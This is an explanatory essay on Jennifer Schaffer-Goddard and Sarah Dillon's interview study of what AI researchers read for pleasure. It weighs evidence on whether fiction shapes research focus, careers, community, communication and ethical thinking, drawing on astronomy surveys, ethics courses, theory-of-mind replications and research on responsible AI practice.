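# Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard on why literature matters for responsible AI research

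## Who is Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard, and what question did she and Sarah Dillon ask?

Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard is a Chicago-born writer and critic who has also researched how artificial intelligence affects society. In 2022 she and Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar at the University of Cambridge, published *What AI researchers read*, a pilot study based on interviews with twenty AI researchers in the UK about what they read for pleasure. Schaffer-Goddard and Dillon argue that literature plays a role in six areas of AI research, including ethical thinking.

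The claim about ethics connects the study with responsible AI, which is research and practice intended to hold AI's builders accountable for its effects on people and society. This work often consists of rules, audits and tests. Schaffer-Goddard and Dillon studied whether the novels AI researchers read affect the work they do. This approach is unusual, and both authors' earlier work helps explain why they chose it.

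### Sarah Dillon and the study of AI narratives

Dillon is Professor of Literature and the Public Humanities in Cambridge's Faculty of English, which she joined in 2014 after eight years at the University of St Andrews. On her university page, *Prof. Sarah Dillon*, she describes her research focus as the "epistemic function and role of stories", where "epistemic" means "related to knowledge". She is more interested in what people can learn from stories than in the claims defenders of literature often make, that novels move readers or make them kinder. She and Claire Craig, a former director of the UK Government Office for Science, applied this idea to policy-making in their book *Storylistening* (2021).

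Much of Dillon's work on AI concerns AI narratives, which are stories about intelligent machines, fictional or not, that shape how people think about AI. Examples include the *Terminator* films and a newspaper column predicting that robots will take everyone's job. Dillon edited a history of such stories, *AI Narratives* (2020), with Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, and co-wrote a 2018 Royal Society report on portrayals of AI. She also directed a programme called "AI: Narratives and Justice" at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge. According to *Dr Sarah Dillon*, a biography from the technology festival CogX, the programme investigated the cultural contexts that shape how people perceive and develop AI.

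Testing whether stories affect how people perceive AI takes different evidence from testing whether they affect how people develop it. Films plausibly colour the public's picture of AI, and a survey can test whether they do. Whether stories also affect AI's development depends on how they influence the people developing it, who know the science and may be much harder to sway. Studying the stories closely can't settle this without evidence about how those readers respond.

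Dillon summarized the study for a London School of Economics blog in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (2022). She writes that enduring and often problematic narratives about AI affect researchers as well as the public, and that they significantly influence how the research develops and how scientists communicate it. On this account, even a researcher who has learned nothing from *The Terminator* has to deal with it, because audiences at public lectures have seen the film and will ask about it.

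Dillon has since turned from studying living researchers to studying the mathematician Alan Turing. She is writing a book, *Turing's Literature*, on what he read, mainly in the five years before his death in 1954. It covers the novelist Samuel Butler and the dramatist George Bernard Shaw, both of whom imagined intelligent machines. Dillon presents the book partly as a contribution to the problem of "how one can rigorously study influence". She can closely read Turing's papers, a radio broadcast and his fiction for traces of other books. Interviews allow researchers to study people who have left no such record, but they rely on what those people remember and choose to mention.

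### Schaffer-Goddard on technology and fiction

Schaffer-Goddard came to the study with experience in journalism and the technology business. She holds degrees from Stanford and Cambridge and has worked in the tech industry for several years, according to *MAKE ME FEEL SOMETHING*, a notice of her first book by the literary agency Agence Eliane Benisti. The notice lists The Nation, The Paris Review Daily and The Times Literary Supplement among the places that have published her, and the Royal Society and the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where Dillon directed her programme, among the bodies that have funded or recognised her research on AI.

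Schaffer-Goddard's view of what fiction can do with technology is clearest in "Ghost Stories From Our Coming Tech Dystopia", her April 2020 review in *The Nation* of Mary South's story collection *You Will Never Be Forgotten*. The ten stories are set in a world very close to the present. In one, a widow left poor by her husband's medical bills works in a warehouse that grows human bodies for their organs, and becomes attached to one of the bodies. In another, a content moderator for a search engine screens violent videos at work and, in her free time, tracks the man who raped her. Schaffer-Goddard places the collection in a genre she proposes to call "dystopic realism", which combines the invention of science fiction with the pace and familiar settings of realist novels and the bite of satire. Her other examples are Ling Ma's novel *Severance* and the subtler episodes of the television series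 *Black Mirror*.

Schaffer-Goddard holds that in a time of rapid technological change, speculative fiction, a broad term for stories that depart from the world as it is, often gives "a clear-eyed assessment of the present". She reads the organ warehouse as the logical end of a health system that already treats care as a commodity, rather than as a forecast. She treats the stories like thought experiments, in which South supposes that one more part of social life is for sale and then follows the people who have to live with it.

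If Schaffer-Goddard is right, an engineer might get more from a story about content moderators, whose work the industry relies on now, than from one about a robot uprising. Her view is relevant to the later study because people tend to assume that fiction matters to technologists for its predictions.

She read the book shortly before the COVID-19 lockdowns and wrote the review in their first weeks. The lockdowns complicated her argument, because people suddenly depended on social media, a favourite target of critics like her. She asks how anyone can keep criticising a technology that has become the only means of contact, and does not claim to know. She still concludes that people who rely on individual goodness to get them through will find themselves hemmed in by market-driven greed, and that "Tenderness will not be enough." This is hard to reconcile with the hope that novels will improve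 AI by improving the people who build it, since a researcher may read widely and reflect seriously and still work for a company with a revenue target.

The same concern with who profits runs through "The Wife Glitch", an essay bylined Jennifer Schaffer. Macmillan's page for South's *You Will Never Be Forgotten* also quotes the Nation review under that shorter name. The essay begins with the problem that the day is too short for everything a modern adult must do, which includes being available for work at all hours, running a household, cooking, exercising, and caring for children and ageing parents. Schaffer argues that for most of Western history, wives did much of this work unpaid. Now apps hand the chores to low-paid strangers, and a small group of men at the top of the tech industry collects the profit.

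The Wages for Housework movement, led by Silvia Federici, demanded pay for domestic labour as a provocation, to expose how much the economy depended on women working for nothing. Schaffer finds it ironic that the wage has now arrived as app subscriptions and gig work. She extends the argument to machines, describing "digital nurses, smartphone secretaries, algorithmic wives" as part of a reaction against women's partial escape from housework. Dillon was working on related subjects at about this time. She published a report on AI and gender in 2019 and an article in 2020 on the "Eliza effect", the tendency to credit a computer program with human understanding. The article ends with a critique of gender.

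In his newsletter response, *The Wife Glitch*, Krycho (2020) agrees with much of this but makes two objections. He complains that Schaffer sees only the state and the market as possible providers of care, when families, churches and local communities do things that neither can. He also thinks the problem is wider than she suggests, because the industry is just as eager to eliminate factory work, taxi driving and farming, which people traditionally associate with men. In his view, it affects everyone whose work the tech economy undervalues.

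The complaint about the state is partly fair, since the remedies she lists are public childcare, wage protection and a basic income. But one of the passages Krycho quotes also mentions women who asked men to do their share at home, which requires neither a government nor a company. His point about men's jobs extends her argument but doesn't refute it. He grants that more of the vulnerable jobs are stereotyped as feminine, and that she hints at the wider problem herself.

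Her first book, *Make Me Feel Something*, extends the criticism from work to the body. She argues that people are overloaded with stimuli while using their physical senses less and less, and she proposes looking for a remedy in touch, taste, smell, sight and sound. When the trade magazine The Bookseller announced the British edition, Schaffer-Goddard said she had been preparing to write it for a decade, while watching "the greedy maw of the tech industry" debase people's embodied lives. Hamish Hamilton planned to publish it in the first half of 2024. Her author page at The Nation later gave the date as 2025, and as of December 2026 there is no sign that the book has appeared.

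The book has no direct connection with AI laboratories, but one of its premises is close to Dillon's. Agence Eliane Benisti describes it as a search for sensory experience and the knowledge that only such experience can give. Dillon wants people to accept more ways of knowing as legitimate, including literature. Both authors were already defending kinds of knowledge that engineers tend to discount. That gave them a reason to ask engineers about novels and some stake in the answer.

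### From famous inventions to ordinary reading

Dillon finds that two well-known examples of literature influencing science are weaker than they seem. Both involve the British science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, and both are the kind people usually cite, in which a writer imagines a device and an engineer later builds it.

Clarke often gets the credit for inventing the global communications satellite. As a young officer in the Royal Air Force, he proposed it in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, not in a story. The usual claim is that readers picked up an idea from fiction and put it to use, but an engineer could have learned of the satellite without reading any of Clarke's stories. Perhaps the same imagination produced both the letter and his fiction, but that would tell us only about Clarke as a writer.

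Fiction did come first with the space elevator, a structure reaching from the ground into space that could carry loads up without a rocket. Clarke wrote about one in his fiction, and the idea inspired Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, to spend six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. They tried to design a pulley that could haul things into space, but failed.

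A leading scientist spent half a year on a problem because of a work of fiction, and nothing came of it. This makes the case a poor example of fiction leading to technology, but better evidence that reading affects what scientists choose to work on. A study of that influence would have to include those months, which a history of successful inventions would leave out.

Dillon concludes that claims of direct influence are very rare, and that many turn out to be apocryphal or at least less clear-cut than they seem. People also repeat the stories about Clarke and Minsky because they are striking, so such stories cannot show how often a scientist reads a novel and does nothing about it. They also show little about influence that doesn't lead to a device. For example, a teenager may decide to study computing because of a book about robots, colleagues may use a film they have all seen as shorthand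 for an idea, or a novel with no machines in it may change how a researcher thinks about other people.

Schaffer-Goddard and Dillon therefore set out to learn, more systematically, how scientists' reading and viewing might influence their work. They chose to study AI and computing researchers and asked about their leisure reading, which could include crime novels and nineteenth-century classics as well as science fiction. In the interviews, researchers could also say that a famous book had made no difference. Schaffer-Goddard and Dillon compared the interviews with existing evidence on each kind of influence. In *What AI researchers read*, they offer the resulting categories as the basis for a taxonomy of the roles literature can play, which others can test with further interviews and quantitative data.

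Dillon's summary uses the term "AI Ethics" and does not mention responsible AI, but the two overlap in their concern with the consequences of research. She argues that fiction helps researchers reflect on the direction of their work and its possible wider consequences. Researchers who will be held responsible for a system's effects need to think about what those effects might be, preferably before they build it, and reading novels is one way they might start.

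## What did twenty AI researchers say about the books they read?

From their twenty interviews, Schaffer-Goddard and Dillon identified six areas in which literature plays a role in AI: research focus, career choice, community formation, science communication, ethical thinking, and the modelling of sociotechnical futures. A sociotechnical future is a possible future described through both its technology and the society that uses it. *What AI researchers read* combines the interviews with existing evidence in what they call a "hybrid approach", which brings together scattered work on a fairly new subject and puts their findings in context. The rest of this section draws on the paper's abstract and on a summary published in August 2022, which Dillon wrote alone.

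Scholars had asserted for decades that literature influences science as much as science influences literature. *On the influence of literature on science* (Dillon, 2018) recounts that the novelist Aldous Huxley thought in 1963 that this went without saying. In 1978 the critic G. S. Rousseau observed that scholars had still examined only science's influence on literature in any detail. In *AI & SF?*, McCarty (2022), who edits the journal that published Schaffer-Goddard and Dillon's paper, repeats their point that empirical studies of AI and science fiction had been lacking, and describes their question as biographical. That description is fair, because they asked what books had done in particular people's lives rather than the much larger question of whether fiction has shaped AI as a whole.

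Dillon had already interviewed scientists in general for *What Scientists Read*, a project she developed at St Andrews. She interviewed twenty, according to the University of Cambridge's *Novel Thoughts*, a film series that the project inspired. She worked with the social scientist Christine Knight and Pippa Goldschmidt, an astronomer who had become a writer. In *Novel Thoughts #1*, Dillon says that many of the scientists had become more open to qualitative research methods because they valued the knowledge that literature offers, even though its stories aren't true.

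### Research focus and career choice

Dillon thinks literature can affect research focus by informing current work or suggesting something new to explore. One interviewee, who works on network technology, said that William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), a novel about hackers in a shared virtual world, influenced his team's research when it came out. He said it made them think about a cooler interface, though it did not supply their research ideas.

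Another interviewee works on affective computing, which tries to make computers recognise and respond to human emotion. She said that Agatha Christie's books had improved her understanding of human behaviour. Readers of detective stories have to work out what people feel and want from what they do and say, which is close to what she tries to make computers do. A study limited to science fiction would have missed this case.

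The existing evidence in this area includes Minsky's failed attempt at a space elevator and cyberpunk's influence on virtual reality researchers. *Neuromancer* is a cyberpunk novel, and Dillon singles out a forerunner of the genre, Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names*.

Reading may also encourage people to enter the field. One researcher said Isaac Asimov's robot stories were a major reason for going into cognitive robotics, which aims to give robots abilities such as reasoning and learning. Dillon describes this as becoming "the real Susan Calvin", after the robot psychologist in the stories.

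For outside evidence on careers, Dillon cites the television documentary *How William Shatner Changed the World*, in which scientists and technologists talk about what drew them to their work. Given its title, the documentary probably featured people because *Star Trek* had inspired them, so it can't show how typical they are.

### Shared books and gatekeeping

Researchers who know the same stories can use them to explain ideas to one another and to their students. Dillon argues that science fiction helps form and sustain communities of AI researchers in this way. At a major UK AI research centre, two communal areas are named after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, the Scottish author of the Culture novels. One researcher said she took this as a signal that it was important to read their work.

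The same signal could put off someone who doesn't know these writers or doesn't like them. Dillon warns that a shared knowledge of science fiction may help some people enter the field but keep others out. She thinks the risk is greatest if white Anglo-American men wrote most of the dominant stories, as the interviews suggest they might have.

Research papers provide separate evidence that the shared list is narrow. Jordan (2019), in *A Meta-Study and Content Analysis of Science Fiction in Computer Science Research*, searched a large library of engineering and computing publications for the phrase "science fiction". He found 1,647 computer science papers and analysed a random sample of 500. They referred most often to a small, mostly Western selection, including Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke, *Neuromancer*, *Star Trek*, *Star Wars* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. These references were in print, so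 the result doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Jordan also found that computer scientists refer to films more often than to books, which suggests that novelists may be more prominent in the common rooms at the British centre than in the wider field.

The evidence that the list keeps anyone out of the field is weaker, because all twenty interviewees were working in AI. A student who felt unwelcome and chose another subject would not have been interviewed. The researcher who noticed the names on the common rooms described pressure to read certain books, not exclusion.

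Astronomers are similarly fond of these references. They use supernova software called TARDIS, after the time machine in *Doctor Who*, and an image viewer called DS9, after a *Star Trek* series. Stanway (2022), in *Evidencing the interaction between science fiction enthusiasm and career aspirations*, surveyed British astronomers and warned that such references may put off about 10% to 20% of their colleagues. She inferred this from how many respondents disliked science fiction or were not fans of it, and did not ask whether anyone had felt excluded. She also did not record respondents' gender or background, so we can't tell from her survey whether the people who dislike the stories tend to be those the stories leave out.

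### Stories that researchers have to answer

Many interviewees said that literature, film and television pass on familiar ideas about AI. Their examples included Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, *The Terminator*, *Star Wars* and *Robot & Frank*, a film about an ageing burglar and his robot carer. Some said these stories had influenced them. They also said they had to know the stories to explain their research to the public. A researcher might use a story as an example of a real technique, or as a starting point for explaining why the science is nothing like the film.

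This area relies less than the others on what people believe about their own minds. Others could observe whether *The Terminator* comes up in public talks, as a researcher might report, but a researcher's claim that Asimov shaped her career is an explanation of her own life and much harder to check.

### Ethical thinking and future societies

Dillon gives two examples from the interviews of fiction helping with ethical thinking, though neither is closely related to decisions about research direction. One researcher said that the films of Andrei Tarkovsky, the Soviet director of *Solaris*, helped with thinking about the question of minds, beyond what the philosophical literature offered. Another said that Gustave Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* helped cultivate an ethical self-consciousness. Flaubert's heroine ruins herself trying to live like the women in the romances she has read, and her story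 could make readers more suspicious of their own motives.

Both researchers described a change in how they think. Neither is reported to have dropped a project, changed a design or raised an objection because of it. Self-examination may well lead to better decisions, but finding out would require following the researchers' decisions, which is hard to do through an interview about reading.

The sixth area is the societies that AI research could lead to. Dillon describes fiction as a source of "anticipatory narrative models", virtual worlds that readers can explore in detail. A technical forecast might predict that machines will do most work by a certain date, but a novelist has to decide how people then spend their days, what they quarrel about and who holds power. Science fiction dominated this part of the interviews. Researchers mentioned Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy, about people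 settling the planet, and Banks's Culture novels, about a rich civilisation administered mostly by benevolent machines.

They also mentioned the life and literature of the Bloomsbury group, the English writers and artists around Virginia Woolf, as a model for a future without work. The model is odd because several members had private incomes and employed servants. Anyone using it to imagine life after work would have to ask who does the cooking and cleaning, the question Schaffer-Goddard had raised in "The Wife Glitch".

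### What twenty recollections can show

Interviews are a good way to discover the kinds of influence books can have. If one researcher credibly describes learning about behaviour from Christie, then reading can have this effect, and a later survey can include a question about it. The categories are more convincing because another team, working with different people, found similar ones.

Thirteen years earlier, Fleischmann and Templeton, in *Science Fiction in the Lives of Scientists and Engineers*, reported on fourteen interviews at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. They used grounded theory, in which researchers build their categories from the transcripts instead of fixing them in advance. Each coded the interviews line by line, and then they compared their lists. They identified eight themes in the influence of science fiction, including ideas and inventions, inspiration, first exposure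 to science, changes of worldview, and shared culture. These overlap with research focus, career choice and community formation in the later study.

The NASA study also shows how much an interview about books can leave out. Fleischmann and Templeton sorted everything people said had influenced their careers into ten groups of factors. Science fiction was one, and the others included the space programme, schooling, family and friends, the job market and luck. An AI researcher who credits Asimov may also have had a good mathematics teacher and a timely job offer, but may not mention them in an interview about reading.

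Twenty interviews provide very little evidence of how common an influence is. Suppose ten of the twenty researchers had said a book affected their choice of career. Even if the interviewers had picked them at random from all British AI researchers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 30% and 70%. People who love novels may also be more willing than others to be interviewed about them. The interviews can establish only that literature is present in AI laboratories, though the paper's abstract presents the six areas as evidence of its "significance" there. Fleischmann and Templeton were more careful, saying their sample was too small to determine how likely any influence was.

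Stanway surveyed a larger group, astronomers at the UK's National Astronomy Meeting in July 2022. She put up a poster with a blank square and invited people to place a sticker on it. One axis ran from loathing science fiction to loving it, and the other from indifference to feeling that it had influenced their career or life choices. She collected 239 stickers from the 643 people attending in person. Of these stickers, 93% showed a liking for science fiction and 69% showed an influence on career or life choices. Stanway recognized that people who disliked the genre might have ignored the poster, but thought it more likely that most non-participants never saw it among about 180 others.

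Two years later, in *On the links between Astronomy, Astronomers and Science Fiction*, Boissier (2024) put similar questions to French astronomers through an online form. The 110 respondents liked science fiction nearly as much as the British had, but only 46% both loved it and felt influenced by it, compared with 66% in Britain. Boissier suggests that the French don't take science fiction seriously as literature and so are less inclined to admit that it influenced them. Differences in samples and methods may also account for some of the gap.

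If Boissier is right, what researchers say influenced them partly reflects how respectable a genre is. AI researchers in a building with an Asimov room may find it easy to credit a robot story for their career, and perhaps harder to credit a romance or a comic. That would distort both the interviews and any follow-up survey.

### Whether reading was the cause

A sincere and accurate memory of loving a book doesn't show that the book changed anything. A child who already likes machines will probably enjoy stories about robots, and may later remember the stories as the start of that interest. Stanway found signs of this in an earlier survey of her own department at Warwick, where several astronomers said their interest in science came first. One compared science fiction with the wonder of reading books about the planets at age five. Others said that real events such as the Moon landings had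 affected them more than fiction had. Fleischmann and Templeton concede that tracing an adult career to childhood reading is highly speculative because so many other factors were involved.

Documents made at the time can help with this problem. In *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) studied what Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who died in 2001, had read. She built an archive of about 37,000 of Simon's documents, searched it with text-mining software to find passages for close reading, and compared his writing with about 450 books from his library. Such records sometimes let a historian check whether Simon read a work before he had the idea it supposedly inspired.

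Wiscomb traces Simon's first book, *Administrative Behavior*, which is about how people in organisations make decisions, to the Greek and Roman tragedies he read and translated. Simon then used his picture of the individual decision-maker in the Logic Theorist, an early AI program that proved theorems. On Wiscomb's account, ancient drama influenced AI through management theory, and Simon himself might not have thought to mention that in an interview. He also pursued a theory of free will in conversation with the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges.

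Wiscomb concludes that literature made Simon receptive to a wide range of methods, much as Dillon had found among the scientists in her earlier project. But the archive doesn't establish that literature was the cause. Simon's papers prove that he translated a tragedy, but the claim that the tragedy shaped his theory of decisions depends on Wiscomb's interpretation of both texts. Simon was also an exceptional reader, and few people now working in AI laboratories will leave records comparable to his.

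### Later research

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested the six areas on a new group of AI researchers. Pintér's *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (2026), a Hungarian review of English-language research on science fiction, AI and robots up to 2025, lists none among its studies of experts. That list also omits Schaffer-Goddard and Dillon's paper, so it could have missed a follow-up. It does include a 2024 survey of 194 employees by Francesca Zoccarato and colleagues, which found that many people don't consider science fiction a legitimate source of ideas at work. That could limit science fiction's effect on research focus, even if researchers read a lot of it at home.

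The closest later study, Mason-Wilkes's *Science fiction in UK Advanced Air Mobility innovation* (July 2026), draws on 22 interviews and five site visits with British companies developing drones and flying taxis. Mason-Wilkes found several of the same uses of fiction. Executives mentioned *The Jetsons* and films with flying cars to explain their products to outsiders, though some worried that the comparison made the products seem unrealistic. One start-up had modelled a prototype on *The Jetsons* so that people would not associate it with military drones.

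Mason-Wilkes's findings on ethics are less encouraging than Dillon's. The people he interviewed mostly treated science fiction as a technical challenge and seldom asked whether the future it showed was desirable. One engineer admired the idea of the AI wingman in the film *Stealth*, though it goes rogue, and his company had a model of a drone designed for the same job. A manager at another company did take *Blade Runner* as a warning about a dark and overbuilt future, but the remedy was to design less intrusive aircraft. However, Mason-Wilkes asked about science fiction at work, and his interviewees might have spoken differently about Tarkovsky or Flaubert.

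## Would wider reading make AI research more responsible?

Dillon addresses most of her proposals to scholars and teachers. She wants further qualitative and quantitative studies to test the six areas and to compare the influence of stories across media, demographic groups and sciences. She wants universities to use literature and literary study in teaching science students, to widen their perspective and prepare them for the ethical questions their research may raise. She calls for research into whom the shared science fiction canon excludes, and thinks that work on early reading could improve schemes for attracting students into science. She also thinks literary scholars can help draw attention to fiction's cognitive value, the knowledge readers gain from it in addition to feelings.

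The advice that AI researchers should read more widely is an inference from Dillon's worry about gatekeeping, not something she recommends. If a field's favourite books come from a narrow group of authors, an obvious remedy is to add books by other people. That might make a laboratory more welcoming without changing its research. For reading to make research more responsible, fiction has to prompt researchers to reflect on their work, the reflection has to change their judgement, and their judgement has to change what they build. The evidence on these points comes mostly from different groups of people: students, paid online participants and software engineers.

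### Fiction in the ethics classroom

Some computer science teachers already use fiction in the way Dillon recommends. Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei (2015), in *Teaching AI Ethics Using Science Fiction*, argue that their colleagues tend to teach from authority, which leaves students poorly prepared for ethical questions with more than one defensible answer. They think science fiction helps because an invented setting lets students discuss a problem without falling back on their existing political positions. One of their examples is Melissa Scott's novel *The Jazz*, in which a teenager steals code that a film studio uses to predict audience reactions and decide what goes into its films. Students can use the story to argue about AI's place in the arts without defending or attacking a real company.

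The University of Kentucky ran a course of this kind in spring 2013. Of the 29 students, 22 filled in an evaluation, rating each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). The average ratings were 3.9 for the course's overall value, 3.6 for its effect on their ability to analyse information, and 3.7 for its effect on their respect for other viewpoints. Burton and colleagues concluded that they had achieved their goal, though they wanted to see results from other teachers and universities.

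The ratings show that the students liked the course and believed they had learned from it, but not whether they reasoned better at the end than at the start, or better than they would have after an ethics course without stories. Some students had also seen the course as a chance to earn credit for reading and watching science fiction, which they enjoyed anyway.

*Experience Report* (Burton, Goldsmith and colleagues, February 2026) describes teaching with stories at six universities in the United States and Canada. All computer science students at the University of Illinois Chicago have to take the course, so the class isn't limited to science fiction fans. About 75% of them reported feeling more empathy or compassion in course evaluations or in final reflections, which students may write partly to please the instructor.

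Many of the Chicago students credited small-group discussion. One wrote that "things I wouldn't have thought about by myself came up through other people." A researcher who reads alone doesn't have these discussions, so the Chicago result is better evidence for Dillon's teaching proposal than for leisure reading.

A few Chicago students complained that the course was too much like an English class. At Simmons University in Boston, students wanted a system that would tell them right from wrong, and some disliked stories that seemed contrived to produce grey areas.

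Burton and colleagues make a good argument for using stories instead of case studies. Whoever writes a case study has already picked out the ethical problem, so students don't have to notice that it exists, which is one of the hardest parts of ethics. In a story, the problem can turn up while the characters are busy with something else, as it might during a research project. Teachers could test this by hiding an ethical problem in a project description and comparing how many students spot it after a term of stories or a term of case studies. The six reports rely instead on ratings, comments and the instructors' impressions.

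### From reading faces to moral judgement

Psychologists have run better-controlled experiments on whether fiction changes how people think, though few of them concern ethics. David Kidd and Emanuele Castano published the best-known ones in *Science* in 2013. They studied theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. They expected literary fiction to improve it because literary characters are complex and often behave unexpectedly, so readers have to work to understand them. They argued that popular fiction depends more on plot.

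In four experiments, people recruited online read a short piece of either literary or popular fiction and then took tests. In the main test, they looked at 36 photographs of people's eyes and chose which of four words described each person's state of mind. Those who had read literary fiction did better in all four experiments. In the largest, their advantage was 1.25 points out of 36.

One of the three popular stories in that experiment was "Space Jockey", by the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein. So even if the effect is real, it supports reading Flaubert more than reading much of what AI researchers say they read.

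Other psychologists had trouble reproducing the result. In *Does reading a single passage of literary fiction really improve theory of mind?*, Panero and colleagues (2016) combined data from three research groups, with 792 participants in total, and found no significant advantage for literary fiction over popular fiction, nonfiction or no reading at all. Kidd and Castano objected that the analysis included people who hadn't really read the texts. Panero's team replied in *No support for the claim that literary fiction uniquely and immediately improves...* that even Kidd and Castano's preferred reanalysis did not reproduce the original pattern.

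The dispute about who had really read the texts mattered to the result. Van Kuijk, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Reading a Short Passage of Literary Fiction*, repeated the largest original experiment with 393 participants and found an advantage of 1.46 points, slightly larger than Kidd and Castano's. They followed the original rule of excluding anyone who averaged less than 30 seconds a page. In an earlier Dutch paper, members of the same team had analysed the same data with somewhat different rules and found no effect. The main change was that they excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on any single page.

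A page held about 1,200 words, so even 30 seconds a page means 2,400 words a minute, roughly ten times normal reading speed. Under the looser rule, a participant could linger on one page and skip the next. Van Kuijk and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter rule is arguably better. When they pooled their result with the original and the other replications, the average advantage was 0.79 points, with a margin of error that just included zero.

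*Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists six papers, of which four report failed replications, one a success and one a mixed result. The success and one of the failures are the two analyses of van Kuijk's data, so the six papers are not all independent tests. The mixed result comes from Kidd and Castano themselves, who ran three replications and judged one successful and two uninformative.

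The wider evidence is slightly more favourable. Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction*, pooled 70 experiments and found that reading fiction improved scores by 0.14 standard deviations on average. At that size, a randomly chosen fiction reader would outscore a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The advantage was smaller, at 0.10, when the comparison group read nonfiction.

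The pooled effect of fiction was reliably above zero for empathy and for understanding other people's mental states, but not for moral cognition, which includes judging whether an action is permissible. Wimmer and colleagues found no significant differences between these outcomes, so fiction may affect moral thinking as much as it affects empathy, but the experiments don't establish that it does affect moral thinking.

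Most of these experiments used short texts, typically 1,500 to 6,000 words, and a lifetime of novels might do more. People who have read a lot of fiction do score somewhat higher on a range of cognitive tests, but people with those abilities may also be more drawn to novels. Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2022) gave 104 people a whole book to read over seven days. The three reading groups developed no differently, even a week later. But with about 35 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as 0.14.

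Liu (2026) is more optimistic in the newest review, *Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction*, which pooled 12 studies and found an overall advantage of 0.23. But Liu cautions that greater empathy doesn't necessarily make people behave better, because they may extend it mainly to their own group.

Fiction could even make judgement worse. Wimmer and colleagues cite experiments in which readers absorbed false information from stories even though they knew novelists make things up. They also raise the possibility of moral self-licensing, in which people become less careful after doing something that feels virtuous. An engineer moved by a novel about a surveillance state, for example, may feel that she has already taken the subject seriously.

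These tests also don't much resemble the decisions AI researchers face. Someone deciding whether to release a system for screening loan applications can't see the applicants' faces, and she has to think about thousands of strangers, some of whom the system will wrongly refuse. A novel might help her imagine one of them, but she would also need to know the error rate and whom the errors affect most.

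### What engineers can do with better judgement

Even if reading improves a researcher's judgement, she still has to be able to act on it. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* (2025) reviews research on why organisations struggle to put responsible AI into practice and identifies four barriers: a belief that technology is neutral, a lack of power to act, the division of work into modules, and organisational culture.

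Fiction seems best suited to challenging the belief that technology is neutral. Some developers think of their work as a length of pipe and feel no responsibility if someone turns it into a gun. A novelist who invents a device usually has to show someone using it and someone else living with the result. A developer who thinks of moderation software as just a way to sort files might see it differently after reading Mary South's story about the woman who watches the videos.

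It is harder for a book to change modular work, in which each developer builds one component and passes it on, so nobody understands the whole system. Ruster describes research by David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus, who found that developers consistently acknowledged harms but considered addressing them someone else's job. A novel that follows one technology through many lives might help a developer picture the whole system, but she wouldn't learn from it who is using her component, or gain a say in what the next team does with it. Widder and Nafus suggest more direct remedies, such as recording a component's known flaws when handing it on and writing ethical requirements into contracts with suppliers.

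The research on power poses the most difficulty for the argument for wider reading. In a 2023 study that Ruster discusses, Widder and colleagues found that software engineers could already identify a wide range of ethical problems without checklists or principles, but struggled to do anything about them. Some kept quiet because they couldn't afford to lose their jobs, feared blacklisting, or needed to stay employed to keep a visa. These engineers had already done the kind of reflection that fiction is supposed to prompt. More reflection might have strengthened their resolve, but it would not have removed those risks. Schaffer-Goddard herself gives a similar warning about relying on individual goodness.

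Researchers who choose their own projects have more freedom than most engineers. Ruster recalls the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who announced in 1947 that he did not expect to publish further work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists". Wiener was an established professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and was secure enough to refuse. If reading affects judgement, it should matter most for people in his position, such as senior academics and the founders of companies.

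Students may also have more freedom before they take a job than after. Goldsmith and Burton, in *Why Teaching Ethics to AI Practitioners Is Important*, argue that training in several kinds of ethical reasoning will help students make ethical decisions about their careers as well as their designs. Testing this would require following students for several years after they graduate and comparing them with others who had no such training.

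Organisational culture affects whether anyone listens to an objection. Developers at start-ups have told researchers that they set aside ethical concerns because they were only building a prototype. But early versions tend to influence the final product. Shared books might help a little, because colleagues who know the same story can use it to bring up an uncomfortable subject. Deadlines, revenue targets and how managers treat people who disagree will have more influence on what happens next.

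There is little proof that reading makes AI research more responsible, but Ruster quotes a 2021 paper by Jessica Morley and colleagues, who also found little evidence that practical tools for AI ethics make algorithmic systems easier to govern. Ruster ranks changing people's aims and assumptions among the interventions with the greatest potential, though she considers it the hardest to achieve. Fiction might help change these, but engineers who want to act on their new views would still need protection when they object.

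### How to read a Culture novel

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which came up in Schaffer-Goddard and Dillon's interviews, suggest that how people read matters as well as what they read. The Culture is a civilisation with no money and almost no laws. Superintelligent machines called Minds run its ships and habitats, and its citizens do much as they please. Banks was a socialist, and in his 1994 essay "A Few Notes on the Culture" he argued that a planned economy could be more productive and more moral than a market.

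Some of Banks's best-known admirers are very rich. Elon Musk named SpaceX's rocket-landing ships after spaceships in the novels, and in 2018 he called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described. Critics accuse such admirers of taking the technology from the novels and ignoring the politics.

Someone interested mainly in the machines may finish the Culture novels wanting to build a Mind. But someone who asks who owns the Minds will find that nobody does, and that the citizens' freedom depends on this as well as on the machines' intelligence. If a private company built something with a Mind's abilities and charged for access to it, the result would be very unlike the Culture.

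Admirers can understand Banks and still disagree with him. Musk may understand the politics well and reject them. Banks also gave readers reasons to doubt his utopia. The main character of *Consider Phlebas* fights the Culture because he distrusts its dependence on machines, and in *The Player of Games* the Culture manipulates one of its own citizens into helping bring down a foreign empire. Careful reading might make someone less enthusiastic about both billionaires and the Culture.

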